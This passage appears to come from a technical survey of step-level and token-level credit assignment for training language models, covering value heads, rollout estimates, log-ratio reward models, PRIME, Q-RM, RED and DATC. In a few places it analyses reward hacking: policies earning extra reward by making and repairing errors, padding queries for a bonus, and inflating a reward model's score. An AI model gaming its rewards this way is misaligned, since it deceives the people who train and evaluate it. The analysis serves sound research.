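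The incremental reward has this form, with $\Phi$ equal to the prefix value before the end and zero at the end. The outcome reward $R$ is still given at the last step. Each earlier step then receives $V_k - V_{k-1}$, and the last receives $R - V_{K-1}$.

The theorem concerns the best policy, not how quickly training finds it, and it assumes a fixed potential. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Ask* that a value predictor trained alongside the policy keeps changing, so the full guarantee holds only as its predictions settle. Changing the reward formula can also break the guarantee.

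### Logarithms, clipping and the running maximum

The table applies four rules to the worked example.

| Step | Chance afterwards | Signed change | Change in logarithm | Falls set to zero | Gain over the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.182 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Makes a slip | 0.20 | −0.40 | −1.099 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects the slip | 0.75 | +0.55 | +1.322 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
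| States the answer | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.288 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The logarithmic rule rewards each step with $\ln V_k - \ln V_{k-1}$. The sum telescopes in the same way, to $\ln 1 - \ln 0.50 = \ln 2$. Because logarithms measure relative change, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 receives the same reward as a rise from 0.50 to 1.00. A wrong final answer would get a reward of minus infinity, so methods that use logarithms apply them to a probability that stays above zero. The rule also penalises risk. If the chance of success is 0.5, a step that moves it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability leaves the average unchanged, but the average logarithmic reward is −0.51.

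Giving falls in predicted success a reward of zero instead of a penalty raises the total to 0.90, while a solution that goes straight from 0.50 to 1.00 still earns 0.50. The extra 0.40 comes from making and repairing the error, and it equals the size of the fall. A policy would earn another 0.40 each time it dropped from 0.60 to 0.20 and climbed back.

Counting only gains over the running maximum removes this extra reward. The repair now earns 0.15, the gain above the 0.60 already reached, and the total returns to 0.50. In general, the total is the highest value reached minus the starting value. This rewards failed responses too much. A solution that climbs to 0.75 and then ends with the wrong answer earns +0.25, whereas the signed rule gives it −0.50. The running-maximum rule therefore needs to be combined with an outcome reward.

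### Three ways to obtain the prediction

All of these rules need a value for each prefix, which developers can estimate in three ways.

| Method | Inputs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value head | Many labelled responses for training | One pass of the network per prefix, after training | Prediction errors can exceed a small increment |
| Repeated rollouts | A policy that can resume from the prefix, and a verifier | Several continuations per prefix | Sampling noise |
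| Probability of the known answer | A reference answer | One pass over the answer's tokens | Measures readiness to answer now, not the chance of success later |

A value head is a small network added on top of a language model to predict reward. It can learn from outcome labels copied to every prefix, as Cobbe and colleagues' per-token scorer did.

### A value head that credits tool calls

Kumar and colleagues use signed increments to train models that can search or run Python code. They divide each run at the points where a tool changes the context. One segment ends when the model has written a query or program. The next ends when the model has replaced the tool's output with a short summary. The last ends with the answer. The value head makes a prediction at each boundary, and all tokens in a segment share that segment's increment. The final reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference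 exactly and 0 otherwise.

In one run, the question was when the director of a film was born. The search returned a passage with the director's name and birth year, so the query received a reward of +0.28. The note kept the name but left out the year, so it received −0.22.

The main baseline was Search-R1, an earlier method for training search agents. The researchers ran it with GRPO, which gives one credit per run, and with PPO, which uses a value predictor at every token. On three sets of questions that need several searches, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% exact matches, compared with 35.5% for Search-R1 with PPO and 31.5% with GRPO. With 3 billion parameters, their model averaged 35.4%, compared with 24.8% for Search-R1 with PPO and 25.8% with GRPO.

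The new model also searched more selectively. On questions that the 7-billion-parameter base model could sometimes answer unaided, the new model used a tool 38.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for Search-R1 with PPO. It was also right more often (87.0% compared with 77.2%).

These systems differ in more than their credit rule, since Search-R1 writes no notes. The researchers therefore ran controlled variants of the smaller model on five benchmarks. One set varied $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the later increments a segment also receives:

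$$A_k = d_k + \lambda d_{k+1} + \lambda^2 d_{k+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, a segment gets only its own increment. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum telescopes to $R - V_{k-1}$, the final reward minus the value before the segment. In the worked example, $\lambda = 1$ gives the four steps +0.50, +0.40, +0.80 and +0.25. The slip gets +0.40 because the response went on to succeed. The policy recovers from that slip one time in five. In the other four cases the slip would get −0.60, so its average over all five is −0.40, which equals its increment. With exact values, the two settings therefore agree on average. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the randomness from later steps but relies on accurate predictions.

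| Variant of the 3-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Own increment only ($\lambda = 0$) | 48.0 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 48.1 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 44.8 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 40.9 |
| Credit for each token, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 40.4 |
| Query and note share one increment | 46.0 |
| Same number of boundaries, at line breaks | 43.6 |
| Same number of boundaries, at random tokens | 42.2 |
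| Value head first trained on unselected runs | 43.6 |
| Value head not trained beforehand | 39.8 |

With everything else fixed, moving from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 0$ improved results by about seven points. The benefit depended on a good value head. When the head was not trained beforehand, the increments did slightly worse than $\lambda = 1$ did with a trained head. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training the head beforehand took 96,000 generated runs and answers and about 420 GPU-hours, roughly as much as the reinforcement learning itself.

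Even the prepared value head was often wrong about individual segments. An annotator checked 261 cases in which a search had found the answer. The predicted value rose in 79% of the cases where the note kept the answer and fell in 72% of the cases where the note lost it.

The researchers also replaced the exact-match reward with F1, a graded score of the word overlap between the answer and the reference. The increments still sum to $R - V_0$, but the value head now predicts an expected score instead of a probability. The average result hardly changed, at 48.2 with F1 and 48.0 with exact match. F1 raised scores on factual questions, from 40.4 to 41.6 on the HotpotQA benchmark and from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue. It lowered scores on arithmetic and financial questions, where an answer with one wrong digit or sign can still overlap heavily with the reference.

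### Estimates from repeated rollouts

The success rate over several rollouts is right on average for the policy that writes the continuations, but noisy. With eight rollouts and a true chance near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18 for one value and 0.25 for the difference between two. The worked example's first increment, +0.10, would be too small to distinguish from that noise, while the changes from the slip and its repair would usually be large enough to detect.

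*PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses eight rollouts to label each step taken by a web-search agent. A step's label is the signed change in the success rate, multiplied by four, so a rise of 0.25 scores +1. A 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict these scores, which the agent never receives as rewards, and to rank pairs of steps. At each turn, the model chooses among four steps that the agent proposes. All four start from the same prefix, so subtracting the success rate before the step cannot change their true order, only the scale on which the model learns.

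The table gives average accuracy on questions that require several searches. StepWiser is an existing scorer that the researchers retrained on the same rollouts with yes-or-no labels.

| Agent | Alone | With StepWiser | With PRInTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 31.0% | 38.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 62.9% | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (one benchmark only) | 40.0% | 41.5% | 44.0% |

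Finer labels explain only part of the advantage. PRInTS also writes a running summary of the search and reads it instead of the full history, and most of the gain depended on this summary. On the three test sets in that comparison, the Qwen agent averaged 36.0% alone, 39.5% when the scorer read the full history, and 47.2% when it read the summary.

Lee, Prasad and colleagues also measured how often rollout noise reversed the preferred step in a pair, using the preference from 32 rollouts as the reference. The preference changed in 3.6% of pairs with four rollouts and 1.8% with sixteen. These figures are probably too low, because the smaller samples came from the same 32 rollouts. Computation is a bigger obstacle than noise, since every rollout is a separate search session, and the researchers gave it as their reason for not using the scores in reinforcement learning.

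The learned scorer also made errors. On one set of questions, accuracy rose as the number of candidate steps grew to eight, then fell at sixteen. With more candidates, the scorer more often rated an exploratory step that looked informative above a correct final answer, until the agent ran out of steps. In one case, the agent correctly guessed "mice", but the scorer gave the answer a lower score for lack of evidence. An exact prefix value would have favoured the correct answer in both situations.

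Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, used rollout increments in reinforcement learning to shorten mathematical reasoning. They cut the reasoning near words such as "however" and "wait", and at each cut had the model answer several times without reasoning further. This takes less compute than continuing the reasoning, but it measures the chance of success if the model stops there.

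Their reward is the signed change in accuracy, except that most changes are close to zero, so a step with no clear effect receives a discounted copy of the next clear change. The rewards therefore no longer sum to the total change in accuracy. Suppose accuracy stays at 0.50 for two steps and then jumps to 1.00. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the rewards are 0.405, 0.45 and 0.50. They total 1.355 for a gain of 0.50, so idle steps before a success increase the total reward.

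In the experiments, however, the responses became shorter. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 12,605 tokens to 7,065, while accuracy went from 28.8% to 29.2%. Ordinary PPO shortened responses only to 11,111 tokens, and using the increments without the look-ahead shortened them to 8,638. The altered rule gave the model more frequent feedback, which seems to have outweighed the incentive to pad.

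### The model's own probability of the answer

If the answer is known, software can append it to a prefix and read off the probability that the model gives it. This needs no sampling and no separate predictor. For a reference answer $a^*$ of $|a^*|$ tokens, the usual measure after step $k$ is the average log-probability per token,

$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|} \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,\ \text{first } k \text{ steps}).$$

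The probability a model gives the final answer partway through a solution measures how ready the model is to give that answer immediately. Halfway through correct algebra, a model may be almost certain to succeed eventually and still give the final number a low probability.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use this measure to decide which parts of a long solution to shorten. They divide the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and reward each step with the running-maximum rule, applied to $\ell_k$. They also penalize any response longer than the typical correct response to the same problem, dividing the penalty among its steps in proportion to $\exp(-g_k/\tau)$, where $g_k = \ell_k - \ell_{k-1}$ is the raw signed gain and $\tau$ sets how unequal the shares are.

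The progress reward and the length penalty treat an error differently. If the worked example's probabilities were those of the known answer and $\tau$ were 1, the slip would earn no progress reward and receive 62% of the length penalty, while the repair would receive 5% of the penalty. The step rewards count only in responses that end correctly, so a failed response gets no credit for promising intermediate steps. Training also rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so the simple total in the table does not exactly match the reward used in training.

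Li and colleagues checked the measure by sampling 16 continuations before and after a step and comparing the success rates. Where the initial rate was below 25%, high-scoring steps raised it by 29 percentage points and low-scoring steps by 14. In another test, they deleted a step and had the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points when the deleted step had a high score, 5.5 when it was chosen at random and 1.3 when it had a low score. The measure therefore tracks usefulness, but the 14-point gain from low-scoring steps suggests that it gives some useful steps low scores.

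The table compares reward designs for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Reward design | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Outcome reward, one length penalty per response | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Step rewards only | 40.9% | 5,205 |
| Outcome and step rewards, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
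| Outcome and step rewards, penalty divided equally | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Outcome and step rewards, penalty divided by gain | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Training with step rewards but no outcome reward left the model less accurate than before. With both rewards, splitting the penalty according to gain rather than equally saved about a fifth of the tokens and barely changed accuracy. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the main benefit of the full method was shorter reasoning. It used 4,324 tokens on average, compared with 6,975 for ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 77.4%.

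In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the same measure to search queries but use a different baseline. After each search, they compute the log-probability of the reference answer given the documents found. They then replace the documents and accompanying notes with those from searches for other questions, and subtract the average log-probability over three such replacements. For a question whose answer was Maximilian Wundt, the log-probability was −1.82 with the real documents and −3.54 with the random ones, a gain of 1.72. Only the query's tokens receive this bonus, which is added to the usual credit for the whole response.

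The gains do not telescope because each search has its own baseline. Liang and colleagues contrast their method with IGPO, which rewards the change in the answer's log-probability from one turn to the next and so follows the logarithmic rule. They argue that this change mixes the effect of the query with the effect of the surrounding reasoning.

The raw gains needed three corrections. A sensible query about the Eiffel Tower had a gain of −0.24, because the page it found mentioned several years and lowered the model's confidence in its already correct answer, 1889. The method therefore ignores gains between −0.5 and +0.5. It also divides the bonus by the length of the query, because the model otherwise wrote longer queries for a larger bonus. Finally, it multiplies negative gains by 0.1, because full penalties taught the model to stop searching.

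Weakening the penalties could again let the model gain reward by making errors and then fixing them. A misleading search stays in the context and lowers the baseline for the next one, so the reward for a later repair can exceed the penalty for the mistake. The researchers report no sign that the model exploited this. On questions that need one search, it averaged 1.3 searches, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine, the method it builds on.

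With a 3-billion-parameter model, IG-Search averaged 43.0% exact matches on seven question-answering benchmarks. AutoRefine averaged 40.5%, and GiGPO, which also credits individual steps, averaged 42.1%. IG-Search beat GiGPO on six of the benchmarks but scored much lower on the seventh, which has only 125 questions. Removing the step bonus lowered IG-Search's average to 40.3%. Keeping the bonus but applying negative gains at full strength lowered it to 39.1%, which is worse than using no bonus.

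The bonus added about 6.4% to training time. It gives feedback when every sampled response fails, where GRPO's outcome credit is zero. This happened on 58% of the questions at the first training step.

### Why a short known answer helps

A short answer makes each of these estimates easy to define. Kumar and colleagues needed outcome labels for 32,000 runs to prepare their value head, and they got them automatically by comparing two short strings. Rollouts require judging several continuations at every step, which would be impractical if a person had to read each one. The probability method needs a particular string to score. If the answer is "1889", nearly every correct response ends in the same few tokens, so the probability of that string reasonably indicates whether the model is about to answer correctly. When an answer has a few accepted forms, Liang and colleagues average over them.

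Programming is already difficult for this approach because many different programs can be correct. Li and colleagues use substitutes such as a program's final output or its function signatures, and they do not address fully open-ended tasks. A model could be about to write an excellent essay while giving the reference essay almost no probability. Rollouts and value heads would still work in principle, but they would need another way to judge each finished essay.

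## Learning token-level rewards from whole-response labels

A token-level reward model gives every token its own reward. Several methods learn these rewards from outcome labels, without needing rollouts from unfinished text or a reference answer. They can therefore train on preferences between two essays just as well as on correctness labels for math solutions. But the label constrains only the score of the whole response, so each method needs its own rule for dividing that score among the tokens.

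Earlier reinforcement learning methods addressed the same problem. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) moves reward from the end of an episode to the actions that led to it. It relies on the result that two reward schemes have the same best policies if they give every policy the same expected total reward. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* later applied this result to language models. Residual loss prediction (Daumé, Langford and Sharaf, 2018) learns a loss for each action from a single loss for the whole episode.

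| Method | What goes in | What training optimises | What each token receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio reward | Labelled or paired responses | The total log-ratio | The token's own log-ratio |
| Q-RM | Paired responses | The gap between average token scores | The token's score |
| RED | A trained reward model | Nothing new | The change in the model's score |
| Sentence-level model | Paired responses | A weighted sum of score changes | A weighted change, at the end of each sentence |
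| DATC | A trained reward model | Nothing new | A share of the response's advantage |

### Log-ratio rewards

A log-ratio reward model has no separate scoring layer, or head. It is a language model $\pi_\phi$ that starts as a copy of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and its score for a response is

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

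where $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The sum appears because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Each term is one token's reward. It is positive if the trained model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does.

DPO already used this score to train policies on preference pairs. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) use it to build what they call an implicit PRM. They train the model on whole responses, then sum the terms within each step to get a step reward. With preference pairs, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on $r_\phi$. With right-or-wrong labels, it is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary ORM, with $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y))$ as the predicted probability that the response is correct.

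The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.05. To predict a 90% chance that a 400-token solution is right, the model needs a score of 2.20, so the 400 log-ratios must add up to about 44. The model can reach that total by making every token about 12% more likely than the reference model does, or by making ten tokens 81 times as likely and leaving the other 390 unchanged, and the loss on this solution is the same either way.

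Yuan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the split into token rewards to be meaningful. They prove that the running total after any token is a kind of average of the model's own final scores over the reference model's continuations, so each token's reward is the change in a predicted score. The proof holds for any pair of language models, including a badly trained one, so the token rewards can be no more accurate than the final scores.

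The researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and checked the final answers. They trained implicit PRMs from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and used them for best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems. Each solution's score was its lowest step reward. The table averages results over three models that wrote the solutions. Where a scorer chose among samples, it also averages over sets of 4, 16 and 64 samples.

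| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, one sample | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary probabilities, no reward training | 45.8% |
| Log-ratio, KTO loss (for unpaired labels) | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on labels from rollouts | 47.8% |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Log-ratio, DPO loss | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd needed about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy model. Llama's own probabilities (second row) already gave about 60% of the DPO version's improvement over a single sample, although Llama had been through preference training of its own. The choice of loss also mattered. The cross-entropy version beat majority voting only when its scores were used to weight the votes.

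Further training on step labels did not help. Across the same nine tests, the DPO version averaged 50.1% with this training and 50.4% without it. Yuan and colleagues caution that the step labels came from noisy rollouts and that a better training method might have used them more effectively.

### Updating the reward model during training

A frozen reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the policy's outputs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, respond with PRIME, which keeps training a log-ratio reward model alongside the policy. The policy, reward model and reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned language model, so every token reward is initially zero. Each round then has four stages:

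1. The policy writes several responses to each problem, four in the main setup, and a verifier labels them right or wrong.
2. The software filters the problems according to how often the policy solved them.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the new labels, using the cross-entropy loss above.
4. The policy takes a training step. The credit for a token combines the verifier's reward with the sum of the token rewards from that position onward.

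According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME compares both parts with the average for the other responses to the same problem. The labels in stage 3 require no extra work, because the verifier has to produce them anyway.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the same kind of baseline, on competition mathematics and programming. RLOO used only the verifier's rewards. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. Each of its steps took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for RLOO, so it took about half the time overall. When both methods ran for 800 steps, PRIME's average test accuracy was still 3.7% higher. PRIME also improved results with REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO.

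It was important to keep updating the reward model during training. The researchers trained another reward model beforehand on 500,000 additional examples. When they left it frozen, it was good at telling right responses from wrong ones at first, but its accuracy fell throughout training, while the accuracy of the updated models rose. Initializing the reward model from the plain fine-tuned model even worked better than initializing it from the one trained beforehand, perhaps because it then began from the same point as the policy.

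These results do not show that the benefit came from finer credit. One experiment compared two ways of using the reward model. Let $v_{t-1}$ be the running total of token rewards before token $t$, and $R$ the verifier's reward. The two formulas for a token's credit were

$$A_t = R - v_{t-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_t = R + r_\phi(x,y) - v_{t-1}.$$

The first uses the running total as a baseline. The second is PRIME's formula before any comparison with other responses, since the token rewards from position $t$ onward add up to $r_\phi(x,y) - v_{t-1}$. PRIME's formula worked much better. The two differ only by $r_\phi(x,y)$, a learned score for the whole response. This score is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the differences between tokens, and the improvement came from adding it.

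PRIME also applies less widely than log-ratio rewards in general, because it requires right-or-wrong outcomes, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out. That paper instead fits a log-ratio model to pairs of runs at the same task, using a loss like DPO's, and gives an agent one reward per step. The reference model is the policy from before the latest update.

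Adding up many imperfect rewards also adds up their errors, and a policy can learn to produce steps that the reward model overrates. The survey describes a method, PURE, that replaces the sum with a minimum so that a few overrated steps cannot make up for a bad one. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's reward as its return, and later steps contribute nothing.

### Separating the scores from the language model

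In a log-ratio model, one set of probabilities determines both what the model would write and how it scores a token. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, argue that these roles conflict, because a model can be confident in a wrong token. Their alternative, Q-RM, takes a prefix and a next token and outputs a free-standing score $Z$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

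$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\,\bar{Z}(y_w) - \bar{Z}(y_l)\,] - \gamma \big),$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the average score of a response's tokens. With the researchers' settings of $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, the preferred response's average has to be 10 points higher before the predicted preference reaches even 50%.

The derivation starts from a second policy, used only for evaluation, whose probabilities come from normalising the token scores in the usual way. For the best such policy, a token's score equals its Q-value (the total reward expected after choosing that token) up to a constant at each position. Training this policy exactly would require a normalising term over the whole vocabulary at every position. Chen and colleagues assume that the best policy gives nearly all the probability to one token at each position, so they drop that term and treat what remains as the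 constant $\gamma$.

If $Z$ is a Q-value, it already includes future rewards, so reinforcement learning can use each token's score directly without adding the later ones. However, the simplified loss drops the normalising term, so it depends only on the averages of unconstrained scores. The link to Q-values holds for the ideal solution of the original problem, and the simplified loss does not enforce it.

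The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions, then used these models to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the policy's average first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, which was 45.33% before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | With PPO | With REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 46.74% | 48.58% |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy loss | 47.00% | 46.70% |
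| Log-ratio, DPO loss | 48.03% | 47.55% |
| Q-RM | 52.59% | 53.28% |

Q-RM's advantage shrinks to two to three points against the best method with whole-response rewards, RLOO with an ORM and four samples per problem, which reached 50.25%. The log-ratio models did about as well as the ORM with PPO but worse with REINFORCE. These results are less favourable to log-ratio models than PRIME's, but PRIME updates its reward model and also uses a verifier's rewards, whereas the reward models here were frozen and used without a verifier.

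Gains were less certain on open-ended instructions. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges each response against one from GPT-4, REINFORCE reached a win rate of 29.3% with Q-RM and 26.4% with the ORM, each with a standard error of about 1.4 points. After a correction for length, the rates were 27.1% and 26.5%.

Ranking accuracy, the usual basis for choosing a reward model, does not fully predict how well the model will work in training. On GSM8K, the ORM ranked complete responses more accurately than Q-RM did, but the policy trained with Q-RM was better.

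### Splitting the score of an existing reward model

Developers often have a trained reward model already. The simplest way to get token rewards from it is to score every prefix and take differences. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards* calls this method RED. The reward for token $t$ is

$$\tilde{r}_t = R_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - R_\phi(x, y_{<t}).$$

These differences sum to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. In the paper's example, the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the answer begins with "Yes" and receives a score of 0.80. RED assigns 0.40 of this to "Yes" and divides the rest among the other tokens, giving each between −0.02 and 0.10. RED requires no further training of the reward model.

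RED's weakness is its prefix scores. The reward model was trained on finished responses, and Rashid and colleagues proved that such training leaves its scores for prefixes unconstrained. The defence of RED relies on the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which implies that even poor prefix scores don't change the best policy.

The split still affects how well training works in practice. An earlier method, attention-based credit (ABC), divides the same final score according to the reward model's attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from different tokens. The table shows results on a question-answering dataset, where GPT-4 compared each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning.

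| Base model | Training | Reward model's score | GPT-4: wins | GPT-4: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | PPO with ABC | −0.43 | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | PPO with RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with ABC | 2.48 | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |

ABC did worse than giving the whole reward to the last token, while RED got a higher score from the reward model. When GPT-4 judged the responses, RED greatly improved the older model's results. For Llama 3, it raised losses almost as much as wins, so the margin between them grew only from 12.5 to 13.0 points. The reward model's score rose by 1.66 in the same comparison, which could be a sign of reward hacking.

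Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use larger pieces and train the intermediate scores. They argue that single tokens seldom mean much in isolation and that even people would struggle to label them. Their software splits a response into $n$ sentences. If $s_i$ is the score after sentence $i$, the response's score is

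$$r_\phi(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(s_i - s_{i-1}),$$

with learned positive weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to this total.

With equal weights, the intermediate scores cancel, and the model becomes an ordinary reward model for whole responses. With two sentences and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is $0.3\,s_2 + 0.4\,s_1 - 0.7\,s_0$. The score after the first sentence, $s_1$, no longer cancels, so the preference label constrains it, but the label still does not show which sentence was better. The researchers based the weights on the idea that a sentence should count more if the text up to that point is closer in meaning to the full response.

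Qiu and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.7% over a whole-response model on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. Language models trained with their rewards also did better on AlpacaEval than those trained with the alternatives.

A third approach avoids scoring prefixes altogether. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, introduced DATC, which works out how sensitive the score of the complete response is to each token. It starts from the advantage $A$ that GRPO would give to every token in the response. One backward pass through the frozen reward model shows how the score would change if the numbers representing each token shifted slightly. DATC converts this into a value $d_t$, which is positive if making the chosen token more likely should raise the score. Token $t$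 then receives

$$\tilde{A}_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{\exp(A\,d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(A\,d_s/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. The researchers also limit the largest weight.

Suppose a response has three tokens with $d$ values of 2, 0 and −1, and $\tau$ is 1. If the response was better than average, with $A = 1$, the tokens receive credits of 2.53, 0.34 and 0.13. If it was worse, with $A = -1$, they receive −0.11, −0.78 and −2.12. In both cases the credits average to $A$ and each has the same sign as $A$, so a good token in a failed response still receives a small penalty.

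The estimate holds the rest of the response fixed. This is reasonable for a rude word in a polite letter, but less so for the first line of a proof, where a different choice would change everything after it. The estimate also treats the reward model as linear, although replacing one token with another can be a large change. Hu and colleagues prove that, within this linear approximation, their weights improve the reward model's predicted score more than GRPO's equal weights do. That score may differ from the actual quality of the text.

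The DATC experiments used two model families, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training in each family started once from a lightly fine-tuned base model and once from the official instruction-tuned model. DATC had higher average scores than GRPO on all four evaluation metrics, including the reward used to train the policy. In further experiments, the gains appeared to depend on which positions received which weights.

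### Many splits fit the same labels

For a two-token response with a total reward of 1, the token rewards could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. Labels on other responses narrow the choice but cannot fully determine the token rewards. Suppose a developer adds 3 to the reward of some opening token and subtracts 3 from the reward of every token that could come next. Every response that starts with the opening token keeps its total, so no number of outcome labels could show whether the original or the modified reward model is right, even though their rewards for the opening token differ by 3.

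This objection does not fully apply to log-ratio models. After any prefix, the trained model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so a developer could not lower the log-ratios of all possible next tokens at once. If the score of every possible response were known, only one set of token rewards would fit. But Yuan and colleagues' training data contained only eight solutions per problem, a tiny fraction of the possible texts. The other scores, and therefore the way each score is split among tokens, depend on how the network generalises.

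The data do not even determine which reference model to use. Yuan and colleagues found that leaving out the reference model when scoring had little effect on best-of-N accuracy, although it changes the reward of every token. Best-of-N accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether a particular split of the reward across tokens is correct.

### How log-ratio models generalise

If generalisation determines the split, what a log-ratio model learns from its examples matters. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare log-ratio models with reward models that have an explicit scoring head, training both from the same language models with the same data and loss. They conclude that log-ratio models depend more on the exact words.

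Suppose the reference model begins its reply to a question with "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If training on pairs that prefer "Yes" to "No" raises the raw score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1, the new probabilities are about 0.70, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.06. "Sure" and "Nope" have both fallen to 0.64 times their old probability, so their log-ratios are equal and the model has learned nothing about which of them is better. A scoring head instead computes its score from the network's internal representation of the reply, in which "Sure" is likely to resemble "Yes", so training that raises the score of "Yes" can also raise that of "Sure".

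Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses, assuming that training doesn't change the internal representations. The log-ratio model's accuracy stays at 50% on tokens absent from the training data. Accuracy can fall below chance when responses are longer and all parameters are trainable. They wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, trained models to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases. The models with a scoring head ranked all the paraphrases correctly, while the log-ratio models were right about 2% of the time.

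The gap was smaller on realistic data, and the scoring head did not always do better. The table gives accuracy in choosing the better response, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New examples from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
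| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New examples from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and programming | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Log-ratio models did much better than the alternative when they moved from chat to mathematics and programming. The word-matching explanation does not account for this result, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

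They also test a rival explanation, that log-ratio models do badly because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are much harder to find than to check. The log-ratio model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the scoring head's 98.0%, but could not write any itself. Similarly, training with the DPO loss produced Yuan and colleagues' best scorer but lowered that model's own accuracy at solving MATH problems from 45.2% to 25.8%.

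PRIME reduces this problem for log-ratio rewards during training by updating its reward model on the policy's latest responses, so the wording it scores stays close to the wording it has just learned from. This does not help a frozen reward model. Razin and colleagues also tested only complete responses, so their results do not measure the quality of individual token rewards. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that token credit learned from a single outcome is noisy and often generalises poorly. It instead assigns credit to whole turns of a conversation.

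### Better training and locating errors

A direct test of token rewards would check whether they drop at the first error in solutions where people have marked that error. None of the results above comes from such a test. During PRIME training, Cui and colleagues track accuracy on whole responses that are right or wrong, and RewardBench also compares whole responses.

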